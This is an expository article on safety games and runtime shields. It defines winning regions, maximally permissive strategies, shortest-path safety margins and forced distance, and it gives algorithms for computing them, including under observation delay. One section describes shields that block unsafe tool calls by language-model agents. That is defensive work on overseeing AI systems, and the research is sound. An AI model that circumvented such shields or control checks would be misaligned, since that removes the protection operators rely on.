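# Shortest-path safety margins in game graphs: defining them, computing them, and when they mislead

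## Safety games, winning regions and shields

A safety game models an agent and its environment as two players who take turns moving through a graph. Some of the graph's states are unsafe, and the agent loses if play ever reaches one. Computer scientists solve these games to build controllers that cannot fail within the model. They also use them to build shields, which are components that block or replace any action after which the agent could no longer guarantee safety.

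Solving the game classifies each state as winning, if the agent can stay safe from there for ever, or losing, if it cannot. A shortest-path safety margin is meant to measure how safe a winning state is by counting the fewest agent moves on any path from it to a losing state. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, used a count of this kind to decide which action a shield should substitute for an unsafe one. Cano Córdoba (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, analysed it further.

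### The game

In the thesis, a game has a finite set of states, divided into agent states and environment states. In an agent state, the agent picks an action, which together with the current state determines the next environment state. In an environment state, the environment picks an outgoing edge, which leads to an agent state. Every state has at least one way out, so a play goes on forever. A round is one agent move followed by one environment move. The game's designer marks some states as unsafe, and the agent wins exactly those plays that never visit an unsafe state.

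The environment player stands for whatever the agent does not control. In one driving model by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, two cars approach a crossing, and a shield guards one of them. A state holds each car's speed and distance to the crossing, and the unsafe states are the collisions. Each car can accelerate, brake or coast for half a second at a time. The unshielded car's choices are the environment's moves.

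Such a game has no probabilities, so a winning strategy must handle every move the environment could make, however unlikely. A win is therefore a worst-case guarantee, but only for the model. It does not cover a pedestrian who runs faster than the designer allowed for.

### Finding the winning region

The winning region, written W, is the set of states from which an agent that sees the current state can avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. Every other state is a lost state. The lost states include the unsafe states and many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but lost at high speed because it cannot brake in time.

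The standard way to find W is to compute the lost states, working backwards from the unsafe ones:

1. Put all unsafe states into a set L.
2. Add every environment state that has at least one move into L, since the environment can choose that move.
3. Add every agent state all of whose moves lead into L, since the agent has no way round it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The states still outside L are W.

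We can run it on a graph of six states. The agent has two actions, "wait" and "advance", and X is the only unsafe state.

| State | Player to move | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | agent | wait → e1; advance → e2 |
| a2 | agent | wait → e3; advance → e3 |
| e1 | environment | → a1 |
| e2 | environment | → a1 or a2 |
| e3 | environment | → a1 or X |
| X (unsafe) | agent | wait → e3; advance → e3 |

L starts as {X}. In the first pass, e3 joins L because the environment can move from e3 to X, and then a2 joins because both of its actions lead to e3. In the second pass, e2 joins because the environment can move from e2 to a2. State a1 stays out because, although advancing leads to e2, waiting leads to e1, which is not in L. State e1 stays out because its only move is to a1. A third pass adds nothing, so L = {X, e3, a2, e2} and W = {a1, e1}, and the agent can stay safe forever by waiting.

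If the agent advances from a1 to e2, the environment can move to a2. From there the agent cannot keep the play out of e3, where the environment can choose X. Advancing looks harmless because neither e2 nor any state directly after it is unsafe, and the environment may instead move from e2 back to a1.

The procedure stops because the graph is finite and each pass before the last adds at least one state. An agent state outside L has a move that stays outside, or step 3 would have added it, and an environment state outside L has no move into L. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls such a set closed, and the agent can keep the play inside it forever. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives each state in L a rank, the stage at which it entered the set. At any state in L that is not itself unsafe, either the environment can move to a state of lower rank or the agent must. The rank cannot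 fall forever, so the environment can force the play into an unsafe state after finitely many moves. Every state is therefore winning for exactly one of the two players. The running time grows in proportion to the number of edges.

Könighofer's (2024) lecture *Reactive Synthesis* does the same computation but starts from the set of all safe states. It repeatedly removes the states from which the agent cannot force the play to stay in the remaining set. In the lecture's seven-state example, one state is unsafe, two more are removed, and four remain.

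### The maximally permissive strategy

A strategy in this setting gives the agent a set of permitted actions, which need not be a single action. The maximally permissive strategy, written ξ, permits in each agent state s every action σ that keeps the play in the winning region:

$$\xi(s) = \{\sigma : s \xrightarrow{\sigma} s' \text{ with } s' \in W\}$$

In the six-state graph, ξ(a1) contains only "wait". No winning strategy could permit more, because any other action lets the environment force failure. In a lost agent state such as a2, the set is empty, so the strategy can't be used to choose an action there.

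The strategy needs no memory, because whether the environment can force a failure depends only on the edges ahead, not on the route to the current state. This holds as long as the agent sees the current state and "unsafe" is a property of single states. If a rule concerns several successive states, the designer can store the recent past as part of the state. Cano and colleagues do this for limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. They prove that a limit on the k-th derivative requires a shield that remembers the last k positions, and that fewer are not enough in general.

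Some requirements have no most permissive solution. Cano Córdoba gives a counterexample with two actions, x and y, where the agent must play x at least once. A shield that enforces this has to overrule y at some moment, because otherwise an agent could play y forever. But an agent that plays y up to and including that moment and x afterwards would have met the requirement unaided, so the shield interferes with it unnecessarily. If the shield waits longer, it still interferes unnecessarily with some other agent. Safety games avoid this problem because there is a definite last point at which the shield can still save the agent, which is the edge that leaves W.

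### Pre-shields and post-shields

Bloem and co-authors introduced shields in 2015, and in 2018 Alshiekh and co-authors applied them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. There are two kinds of shield. A pre-shield offers the agent only the actions in ξ(s), where s is the current state. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is not in ξ(s), replaces it with one that is.

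*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the practical drawbacks of pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list of actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can bias the learning, since the action the agent chose is not always the one that took effect.

A shield could guarantee safety by ignoring the agent and playing its own winning strategy, so a useful definition must require more than safety. Cano Córdoba compares shields by the situations in which they overrule the agent's chosen action. A shield is minimally correct if it guarantees safety and, for every agent, overrules it only where every other correct shield would too. The thesis proves that the pre-shield built from ξ is the only minimally correct pre-shield.

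The definition settles whether a shield should allow a play that stays safe only by luck. In the six-state graph, an agent might move to e2 and then happen to return to a1. This play never reaches an unsafe state, and under a 2017 definition by Könighofer and co-authors, a shield should have allowed it. Cano Córdoba uses a similar small game to reject that reading, because the play passed through a lost state and only the environment's choice kept it from reaching an unsafe one.

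The theorem doesn't determine which safe action a post-shield should substitute for an unsafe one, and the safety margin is one way to choose. Any post-shield that passes the actions in ξ(s) is minimally correct, whichever winning strategy supplies its replacements. Suppose that accelerating is unsafe and that braking and coasting are both safe. Minimal interference rules out accelerating but doesn't determine which of the other two to use, and neither does the winning region, since both keep the play inside it. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice to the user and list some candidates: a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest computed risk, or the safe action that the agent itself rates highest. Another option is to score each state in W and pick the action that leads to the best score. Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried two such scores, the safety margin and the largest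 observation delay that a state can tolerate, hoping that the shield would then have to intervene less often.

All of this requires the whole graph. Without it, a shield can search a few moves ahead from the current state. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to Atari games, using only the emulator. The paper defines 42 safety properties for 31 games, such as keeping the duck away from the cars in *Freeway*, and reports that all six trained agents in its comparison violated 24 of them. The look-ahead shield made every agent satisfy the properties that need little foresight, but it can miss dangers beyond its search depth. In the six-state graph, a one-round search from a1 allows advancing, but once the play reaches a2, no safe action remains. A two-round search would have found X.

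### Shields in 2026

Much recent work puts shields around language models that act by calling software tools. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel, and uses language models to translate it into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. A standard construction turns the result into a two-player game in which the agent chooses a tool call and the environment chooses its outcome. The shield applies the winning-region test, blocking calls that break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable. In the travel example, the call that ends the task is unsafe while a required booking is outstanding.

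*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) estimates a shield from logged behaviour and tests seven agents with and without it. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across agents; with it, no agent was unsafe in any of its 150 episodes. The shield also raised one small model's task completion rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. *SiLR* (2026) applies shielding to language-model agents that operate a power grid, including when the grid is already in violation and has to recover over several steps, a case where the classical shield is of no use.

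Pranger and Könighofer report that researchers still make little use of shields in reinforcement learning, where shields have the longer history. Shielding requires a formal model of the environment, which takes expertise and effort to write, and their own tool can so far handle only small state spaces.

### Observation delay

So far the agent has known the current state. But real sensors, networks and processors take time, so a car that detects a pedestrian at one spot has to act safely for every spot the pedestrian could have reached since. The observation delay δ is the number of rounds by which the agent's knowledge of the state lags behind the actual state. The agent sees the current state when δ = 0, but when δ = 2 it sees the state from two rounds ago and must choose its first two actions before seeing any state.

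The agent can keep a list of its last δ actions, which it has sent but whose effects it has not yet seen. It can then find every state the play could now be in by starting from the last observed state and applying the listed actions in order, allowing every possible environment move in between. In the six-state graph with a delay of one round, suppose the agent last saw a1. If the list holds "wait", the play must be in a1 again. If it holds "advance", the play is in a1 or a2, and the agent cannot tell which. The next action has to be safe in every state that remains possible, so an agent with delayed information may be unable to guarantee safety when starting from some states in W.

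The theory is the same whether observations arrive late or actions take effect late. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025), which studies delay in continuous-time games, assumes the latter and notes that this loses no generality.

The list of sent actions can determine whether the agent has a winning strategy. Cano Córdoba illustrates this with a game of two actions, *a* and *b*, and a delay of one round. After *a*, the play may have reached a state where *b* is unsafe, and after *b*, one where *a* is unsafe. An agent that remembers its last action can safely repeat it. An agent with the same observation but no list has no action that is safe in every case, and so has no winning strategy from that state.

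## Defining the margin: which failure, whose moves, which path

For an agent that sees the current state, the winning region W separates winning states from lost ones but does not rank the winning states. The safety margin does. Cano Córdoba calls it the robustness value and defines it for an agent state s as

$$\varphi_r(s) = \min\{k : F_k(s,\bar\sigma) \not\subseteq W \text{ for some } \bar\sigma \in \mathcal{A}^k\}$$

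Here 𝒜 is the set of the agent's actions and σ̄ is a sequence of k of them. F_k(s, σ̄) is the set of all agent states that the play can reach when the agent plays σ̄ from s and the environment makes any of its available moves in between. The margin is the smallest number of rounds in which some combination of agent actions and environment moves leads to a lost state.

A lost state has margin 0 because the play is outside W before anyone moves. A winning state has a margin of at least 1, or infinity if no path leads from it to a lost state. In the six-state graph, a1 has margin 1 because the agent can advance and the environment can then move to a2.

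### The ledge

Suppose an agent walks along a ledge with positions 0 to 8, where 0 is a fall. In each round the agent moves by −1, 0 or +1, and a step up from 8 leaves it at 8. Then, if the agent is above position 2, wind may push it one step towards 0. Positions 1 and 2 are on sliding ground, so an agent that starts a round there moves one step towards 0 whatever it does.

An agent at 2 falls two rounds later, so positions 0, 1 and 2 are lost. Positions 3 to 8 are winning, because an agent at 3 can step up to 4, and the wind can push it back no further than 3.

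From position 5 without wind, the agent needs three steps down to reach 2, so the margin is 3. With wind, the first round can take it from 5 to 3 and the second from 3 to 2, so the margin is 2. The table gives the values for every position. Its last column is the forced distance, the number of rounds within which the environment can force a fall however well the agent plays.

| Position | Margin, no wind | Margin, wind | Fewest moves to the fall, wind | Forced distance |
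|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | ∞ |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ∞ |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | ∞ |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 | ∞ |

### Lost states or unsafe states

In 2023 Cano Córdoba and colleagues described the robustness value as the length of the shortest path to any unsafe state, and the text of the thesis repeats this. In the formula, the path ends earlier, at the first state outside W. The mismatch is partly due to vocabulary, because Cano Córdoba often calls a state safe when it lies in W, which would make every state outside W "unsafe". But the thesis also uses "unsafe" for the states that the designer forbids, including in the example that goes with the definition. In that example, the agent and the environment take turns moving one robot across a grid with two forbidden fields. On the agent's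 turn, every state in which the robot is not on a forbidden field is winning, so both readings give the same number.

The two readings differ on the ledge. The value from position 5, counted to the fall itself, is 5 without wind and 4 with it, 2 more than the margin in each case. The difference is 2 from every winning position, so a shield that ranks positions would rank them the same way under either reading.

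In other games the order can reverse. Suppose one state is three moves from a sheer cliff, and another is one move from the top of an icy slope, where an unstoppable slide to the bottom takes ten rounds. The values are 3 and 1 when counted to the first lost state, so the state near the cliff looks safer. They are 3 and 11 when counted to the fall, so the state near the slope does.

The number of moves to the nearest unsafe state can also be the same for a winning state and a lost one. In the pedestrian scenario of the 2023 paper, a car can gain or lose 1 m/s in each half-second round, and a state is unsafe if the car is doing more than 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead. If we ignore the model's rounding of distances, a car doing 12 m/s, 30 metres from the pedestrian, can be in an unsafe state after four rounds if it accelerates. Even if it brakes fully and the pedestrian stands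 still, it is in one after six rounds, at 6 m/s. A second car, doing 4 m/s at 18 metres, can also reach an unsafe state in four rounds if it accelerates and the pedestrian walks towards it, but it can brake to 2 m/s in two rounds and stay safe. Both cars are four moves from an unsafe state, but under the formula in the thesis the first has margin 0 and the second has a positive margin.

F_k contains only agent states, so under this formula a play that passes through an unsafe environment state and then returns to W would not count as a failure. A designer can prevent such returns by making unsafe states impossible to leave.

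### Which moves count

Only the agent's moves count toward the margin. Cano Córdoba points out that a margin of k corresponds to a path of 2k states, half the agent's and half the environment's. Since the players strictly alternate, counting both players' moves would double every margin without changing the ranking.

Each round adds 1 to the count, however far the environment moves the play. From position 8, the margin is 6 without wind. With wind it is 3, because each round can cover two positions. A stronger wind that could push the agent two positions at a time would reduce it to 2.

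The margin therefore depends on how the designer divides time into rounds. In the driving model, a margin of 4 means two seconds. With quarter-second rounds, the same situation would have a margin of about 8, although the car would be no safer. Margins can be compared within one model, but not between models with different rounds.

The margin counts every agent move on the path, whether it is a blunder or the best move available. Resilience instead counts only the disturbances that divert an agent from its chosen moves. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019) studies resilience for games on infinite graphs.

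### Who chooses the path

A safety game already treats the environment as hostile. The margin also assumes that the agent is heading for failure, since the formula counts any sequence of agent actions and environment moves that leads out of W. Few agents would play like that, but the assumption makes the margin a lower bound for every agent. From a state with margin k, no play can leave W in fewer than k rounds. A single round can therefore lower the margin by at most 1.

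Forced distance assumes the opposite about the agent. Write m for the margin and f for the forced distance, and let s′ range over the agent states to which the environment can move after action σ. For a winning state s,

$$m(s) = 1 + \min_{\sigma}\min_{s'} m(s')$$

and for a state s that is not yet unsafe,

$$f(s) = 1 + \max_{\sigma}\min_{s'} f(s')$$

with m = 0 at lost states and f = 0 at unsafe ones. The environment minimises in both formulas. The agent minimises in the first and maximises in the second.

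Forced distance is the older idea. The standard solution of a safety game produces it as a by-product, as the rank of each lost state, counted in rounds. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Reachability Games*, count the same quantity in single moves by either player. A winning state has no rank. By the usual convention, stated in *Strategy Iteration using Non-Deterministic Strategies for Solving Parity Games* (2008), the minimum of an empty set is infinity, so the forced distance is infinite throughout W.

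Forced distance therefore can't rank winning states. On the windy ledge, it is infinite at both positions 3 and 8, although an agent at 3 has only one safe action and an agent at 8 can safely take any action for two rounds. Among lost states, forced distance can rank positions but the margin can't. The margin is 0 at both 1 and 2, although an agent at 2 has one more round before it falls.

### Why a fixed look-ahead can miss lost states

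A shield that searches a fixed number of rounds ahead uses neither W nor the margin. It accepts an action if the agent could then avoid unsafe states until the search ends, so it accepts an action that leads to a lost state if that state's forced distance is greater than the number of rounds left in the search. From position 3 on the ledge, a two-round search accepts a step down to 2, because the second round ends at 1 and the agent has not fallen yet. A three-round search finds the fall. If the sliding ground were 100 positions long, the search would need 101 rounds.

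Longer searches converge on the right answer. On the ledge, the agent can avoid a fall for one round from positions 2 to 8, and for two rounds from positions 3 to 8. The second set is W, and a longer horizon removes nothing more. In any finite game the set stops shrinking at W, though this can take nearly as many rounds as there are agent states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the continuous counterpart, in which a finite horizon identifies only the states that are safe for that long, and the set of permanently safe states is reached in the limit, provided the computation converges.

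Giacobbe and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2021 experiments on Atari games. To test an agent against a safety property, they started the game 30 times, waiting a different number of frames each time before handing over control, and counted the property as satisfied only if all 30 runs stayed safe. Of 301 agent-property pairs, 72 passed. They then gave two of the agents, trained with DQN and IQN, a shield that looked five steps ahead. Before each move, the shield simulated possible continuations in the emulator and chose the agent's most preferred action that began a safe five-step path. If it found no such path, it kept the agent's original choice.

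They called a property shallow if, for every violation, the agent could still have stayed safe from some state at most ten frames earlier. Not overheating the gun in *Assault* is shallow because holding fire prevents overheating even in the last frame before it would happen. With the shield, the agents satisfied the shallow properties, but the DQN agent still violated 26 others in every run, and the IQN agent 21. In *Bowling*, one property requires the player to hit at least one pin, and the throw decides this hundreds of frames before the ball arrives. Once the ball is on course to miss every pin, the state is lost, but a five-step search cannot detect this.

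Extending the search takes much more computation, because n actions and a horizon of H steps give up to n^H paths to check. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which makes about 1.9 million paths for five steps and 3.6 trillion for ten. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and looks for alternatives only if that plan fails. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) keeps the simulation short, runs it in a learned model instead of the emulator, and adds learned estimates of the harm that would come after the simulation ends. As a result, its guarantees are only probabilistic.

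In robotics, the counterpart of the lost states is the inevitable collision set, which *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) defines as the states that will inevitably lead to a collision. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) reports that, in later experiments with a safety controller for autonomous vehicles, a much longer horizon eliminated all collisions, but the controller then took over far more often.

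A short search can still give a lasting guarantee if it has to end somewhere known to be safe. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) requires the planned manoeuvre to reach a set of states in which a known strategy keeps the car safe forever. This method can rule out safe moves. Suppose the designer of a shield for the windy ledge knows only that positions 5 to 8 are safe for an agent that keeps stepping up. Because the wind could push the agent from 5 to 4 and cancel every later step back, the shield must forbid standing still at 5, even though position 4 is also in W.

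### What the margin means behind a working shield

A shield built from W keeps the play in W forever, as long as the model is right, so the time to failure is infinite from every winning state. The margin instead measures how soon the shield may have to step in. From a state with margin k, the earliest this can happen is on the agent's k-th move. On the windy ledge, an agent at 5 has margin 2 and can make any first move. If it steps down and the wind takes it to 3, the shield must reject two of its three actions on the second move. The count to the fall measures how soon the agent could fall if the shield broke down, and it is 4 when the agent starts at 5.

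This explains why the margin might help a shield choose between safe actions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues expect a shield that maximises the margin to intervene less, because they take a high value as a sign that the agent is in a state that satisfies the safety requirement easily. The definition only partly supports this, since it guarantees a number of rounds without intervention but implies nothing about how often the shield will intervene after that. An agent that always steps up never needs the shield, even from position 3, while a reckless agent starting from position 8 can need it on its third move.

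The margin also doesn't reflect how many ways there are to reach a lost state. With wind, positions 5 and 6 both have margin 2. From 6, the agent can reach a lost state in two rounds in only one way, by stepping down twice with the wind blowing both times. From 5 there are four ways, and in two of them the agent steps down only once.

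## Computing the margin by breadth-first search

Once a designer has solved the game, one more pass through the graph gives the margin of every state. Cano Córdoba names the method, breadth-first search, which explores a graph in order of distance from its starting point. Here the search starts from all the lost states at once and runs backwards along the moves, adding 1 for each agent move and 0 for each environment move:

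```
solve the game to obtain W
for every state s:
    if s is outside W:  dist[s] ← 0, add s to the queue
    otherwise:          dist[s] ← ∞
while the queue is not empty:
    remove the state t at the front of the queue
    for every move s → t with dist[s] = ∞:
        if s is an agent state:  dist[s] ← dist[t] + 1
        otherwise:               dist[s] ← dist[t]
        add s to the back of the queue
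```

When the queue is empty, dist[s] is the margin of each agent state s.

The windy ledge has 18 states, because each of its nine positions occurs once with the agent to move and once with the wind to move. The search gives them these distances:

| Distance | Positions, agent to move | Positions, wind to move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 5, 6 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 7, 8 | 8 |

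Position 3 is winning when the agent is to move but lost when the wind is, since the wind can push the agent to 2. The agent can reach that lost state by standing still at 3 or stepping down from 4, so positions 3 and 4 get distance 1 when the agent is to move. The wind can push the agent to 3 or 4 from positions 4 and 5, so these also get distance 1 when the wind is to move, because the wind's moves don't count toward the distance. The agent can reach those states from 5 and 6, which get distance 2 when the agent is to move, and the search continues up to position 8.

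### Why the first value is the right one

The search never revises a value, so the first one that a state receives has to be its shortest distance.

States leave the queue in order of distance, starting with the lost states. Any environment state with a move to a lost state is itself lost, so processing the lost states can add only agent states, at distance 1. Processing those agent states adds environment states, also at distance 1, and processing these adds agent states at distance 2, and so on.

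Suppose some states end up with a wrong value. Let s be the one whose shortest path to a lost state has the fewest moves, and let t be the next state on that path. The value of t is right, because its own path has fewer moves. By the time t leaves the queue, s has received a value, either from t or from a state that left earlier and so was no farther from a lost state. Every move out of s costs the same, 1 or 0 depending on whose turn it is, so the value of s is at most its true distance. It can't be lower, because each value is the length of an actual path. The value of s is therefore right, which contradicts the assumption.

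The argument relies on the players alternating. If the environment could move twice in a row, the program would have to put states found through environment moves at the front of the queue to keep it in order.

### One search instead of many

A forward search from a state s also finds the shortest path to a lost state, but it gives only the margin of s. Cano Córdoba's gridworld has 63 fields, two of them forbidden, so the forward method would need 61 searches. One backward search can replace them because the margin does not depend on which lost state is nearest, so the search can start from all the lost states at once. The backward search also reuses earlier results where shortest paths overlap. On the windy ledge, a shortest path from 8 runs through 6 and 4, and the search has already found the distance from 6 when it reaches 8.

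A forward search is still useful when the program needs the margin of only one state, because the search can stop at the first lost state it reaches. It may also be the only option if the program can simulate moves but has no list of the moves that lead into a state.

### Cost

Cano Córdoba states that computing all the margins takes time and memory proportional to the number of states, O(|S|). The usual bound for breadth-first search is O(|S| + |E|), where E is the set of moves, because the search may have to examine every move once.

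The two bounds agree when there is a fixed limit on the number of moves per state. In the gridworld, each player has five moves, so the 126 states have at most 630 moves in total, and a larger grid would still have at most five per state. The bounds differ when the number of choices the environment has in each state grows with the size of the game. If each of 1,000 environment states could lead to any of 1,000 agent states, the game would have 2,000 states and more than a million moves.

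*Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) gives the same bound for solving a safety game, so computing the margins adds little to the work of finding W. The work of analysing observation delay, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the delay.

### Computing forced distance

The procedure that solves the game also gives the forced distance. It starts from the unsafe states, and an agent state joins only when all its moves lead to states already reached. To keep track of this, the program gives each agent state a counter, left[s], which starts at the number of moves the agent has there. The line for agent states in the pseudocode then becomes:

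```
if s is an agent state:
    left[s] ← left[s] − 1
    if left[s] = 0:  dist[s] ← dist[t] + 1, add s to the queue
```

The last of the agent's moves to be used up leads to the successor with the largest forced distance, so the state gets the value of the agent's best play.

On the ledge, all three actions from position 1 lead to the fall, so its counter drops from 3 to 0 and its forced distance is 1. Position 2 is next, with forced distance 2. At position 3, stepping down and standing still both lead to states that the search has reached, which lowers the counter to 1. But stepping up leads to position 4 with the wind to move, and the search never reaches that state, so the counter stays at 1 and the forced distance stays infinite. The margin search, by contrast, reaches position 3 as soon as it finds one action that leads to a state it has already reached.

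The counters keep the running time linear. Without them, a program would have to reread the graph on every pass to find the agent states with no safe moves left. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) uses such counters to remove the lost states layer by layer, looking at each edge at most once. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) does less work. It creates a state's counter only when one of its successors first joins the lost set, so the running time depends only on the number of moves into lost states.

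The counter search reaches exactly the lost states, so a program can run it first and start the margin search from those states. The first search gives each lost state a forced distance, and the second gives each winning state a margin.

### Moves with unequal costs

If actions take different amounts of time and a designer may want the margin in seconds instead of rounds, the first value the search assigns to a state can be wrong. Suppose stepping down on the windy ledge takes three seconds and the other two actions take one. From position 4, the agent can step down to 3 and the wind can push it to 2, which takes one round and three seconds. If the agent instead stands still twice and the wind pushes it both times, it reaches 2 in two rounds but only two seconds. Breadth-first search would find the one-round route first and keep the value 3.

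Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths with unequal costs, treats that 3 as provisional. It repeatedly takes the state with the smallest provisional value and only then fixes that value. Position 3 has a provisional value of 1, so the algorithm takes it before position 4 and finds the two-second route before fixing position 4's value. The margins of positions 3 to 8 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, so positions 3 and 4 no longer tie. Keeping the states sorted adds a logarithmic factor to the running time.

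Computing forced distance requires a two-player version of the algorithm. *Two-person Positive Shortest Path Games Have Nash Equilibria in Pure Stationary Strategies* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2024) gives one in full and credits it to Khachiyan and co-authors (2006, 2008). In these games, one player may block some of the moves at each state, and the other takes the shortest route that remains. The algorithm considers moves in order of the total length of the route to the target through them. If the first player can block a move as well as those already blocked at that state, the algorithm blocks it. Otherwise, the total length through that move becomes the state's final value.

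We get the forced distance by letting the agent block all but one of its own moves and none of the environment's. Each agent state then takes its value from the move that gives the highest value, as it does with the counters. The same algorithm gives the margin if the agent can block nothing. Limits between these two are also possible. If every action again counts as 1, position 4 on the windy ledge has the value 1 when the agent can block nothing, 2 when it can block one action at each position, and infinity when it can block two.

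The limit on blocking has to apply to each state separately. Andersson (2008) points out in *Solving Min-Max Problems with Applications to Games* that with a single budget for the whole graph, the longest distance the blocker can enforce is NP-hard even to approximate within a factor of less than 2. Andersson also shows that some problems become easier when a path's score is its largest or smallest cost instead of the sum. A designer could use such a score to find how strong the wind's strongest gust must be to blow the agent off the ledge. With a separate blocking limit at each state, Andersson's method solves problems of this kind in almost linear time.

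Both versions of Dijkstra's algorithm require non-negative costs, since a negative cost further along could lower a route's total after the algorithm had fixed it. The costs don't affect which states are lost. *To Reach or not to Reach?* (2014) shows that the cost is infinite exactly where the player heading for the target cannot force the play to reach it, and this depends only on the moves. A designer can therefore change the costs without solving the game again.

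### Errors that give a wrong number

Several programming mistakes produce a complete and plausible table of margins. This is what they do to the winning positions on the windy ledge:

| Search | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Follows moves forwards from the lost states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Counts the environment's moves | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
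| Starts from unsafe states only | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses the shielded graph | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

A search that ignores the direction of moves can give wrong margins. A program that stores each state's successors can easily follow them forwards by mistake. It then measures how quickly the agent could climb away from danger, which takes longer on the ledge than falling does because the wind only pushes down. A search that follows moves in both directions happens to give the right numbers here, since the agent can undo most steps. But if the simulator puts the agent back at position 8 after a fall, that search treats the restart as a way to fall and gives position 8 a margin of 1.

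If the search also counts the environment's moves, a margin of k becomes 2k − 1, so every finite margin in W is odd. The 1 is subtracted because the search starts from lost environment states as well as lost agent states, so the path ends at the agent's last move. A rule such as "keep at least three rounds away" would now allow positions 5 and 6 if its threshold stayed at 3, because their margin rises from 2 to 3.

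If the search mistakenly starts from the unsafe states, some lost states will have values above 0. On the ledge, for example, the lost positions 1 and 2 get the values 1 and 2.

**Searching the shielded graph** gives every winning state an infinite margin, because only the agent's moves lead out of W and the shield removes them. The same happens if a program builds its graph by recording a shielded agent, because the recording contains no lost states for the search to start from. This error can be hard to notice because an infinite margin is correct in games where no path leads from W to a lost state.

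A program can catch all of these errors by running two checks on the finished table. First, the value must be 0 at every lost agent state and nowhere else. Second, the value at every winning agent state must satisfy the formula for m(s), which is 1 more than the smallest value one round later, with all the agent's actions allowed, including those the shield would block. Only the correct table passes both checks. From any state with a finite value k, some sequence of moves lowers the value by 1 each round until it reaches 0, so a lost state can be reached in k rounds. No shorter path exists, because in a table that passes the second check the value can fall by at most 1 per round. For the same reason, a state with an infinite value has no path to a lost state.

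## When the agent sees the state late: long margins that give no protection

When the agent sees the current state, the environment can't force a failure from a winning state, because the play leaves W only if the agent takes an action outside ξ(s). A finite margin therefore describes a path whose last agent action is an avoidable mistake.

When the agent observes the state late, it may not know which of two states it is in. If no action is safe in both, any action it takes may be a mistake, even when the safety margin is long.

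### Two lanes

Suppose a car comes to a fork and reaches an obstacle m rounds later, at the end of the lane it took. In the first of those rounds, the environment chooses whether the car enters lane A or lane B. The agent can steer left or right, but steering makes no difference until the obstacle, which the car must pass on the left in lane A and on the right in lane B. Once past it, the car is safe forever.

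The margin at the fork is m + 1, because the car needs m rounds to reach the obstacle and one wrong action to hit it. When the car reaches the obstacle, an agent with an observation delay of δ rounds sees where the car was δ rounds ago. If δ is at most m − 1, the car was already in a lane, so the agent knows which way to steer. If δ = m, the agent sees the car still at the fork, and neither action is safe in both lanes. The longest tolerable delay is therefore m − 1.

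Even at δ = m, the environment can't force a crash, because it has to choose the lane before it knows which way the agent will steer at the obstacle. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Kröger and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar guessing game in which neither player has a winning strategy under any positive delay. The states from which the environment can force a failure are the lost states, whatever the delay. When delay removes the agent's guarantee of safety from a state, neither side can guarantee the outcome there.

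In the lanes example, an agent that picks a lane by coin toss when it reaches the obstacle survives with probability one half. Fränzle and colleagues prove that for every rational number between 0 and 1, there is a game under delay in which the agent's best randomized strategy wins with exactly that probability. A shield that has to guarantee safety can't rely on such odds, so it must treat these states as lost.

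### Delay tolerance

The delay tolerance of a state is the largest observation delay under which the agent can still guarantee safety from it. Cano Córdoba calls it the controllability value. For an agent that remembers every action whose effect it has not yet seen, the definition is

$$\varphi_c(s) = \max\{\delta : \xi_\delta(s,\bar y) \neq \emptyset \text{ for some } \bar y \in \mathcal{A}^\delta\}$$

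Here ξ_δ(s, ȳ) is the set of actions that are safe to send next if the agent last saw s and has since sent the δ actions in the list ȳ. A lost state gets the value −1 by convention. If every delay is tolerable, the value is infinite.

A state that tolerates a delay of δ rounds also tolerates every shorter one, since the agent can ignore its fresher information. If the delay varies, the shield is computed for the longest one.

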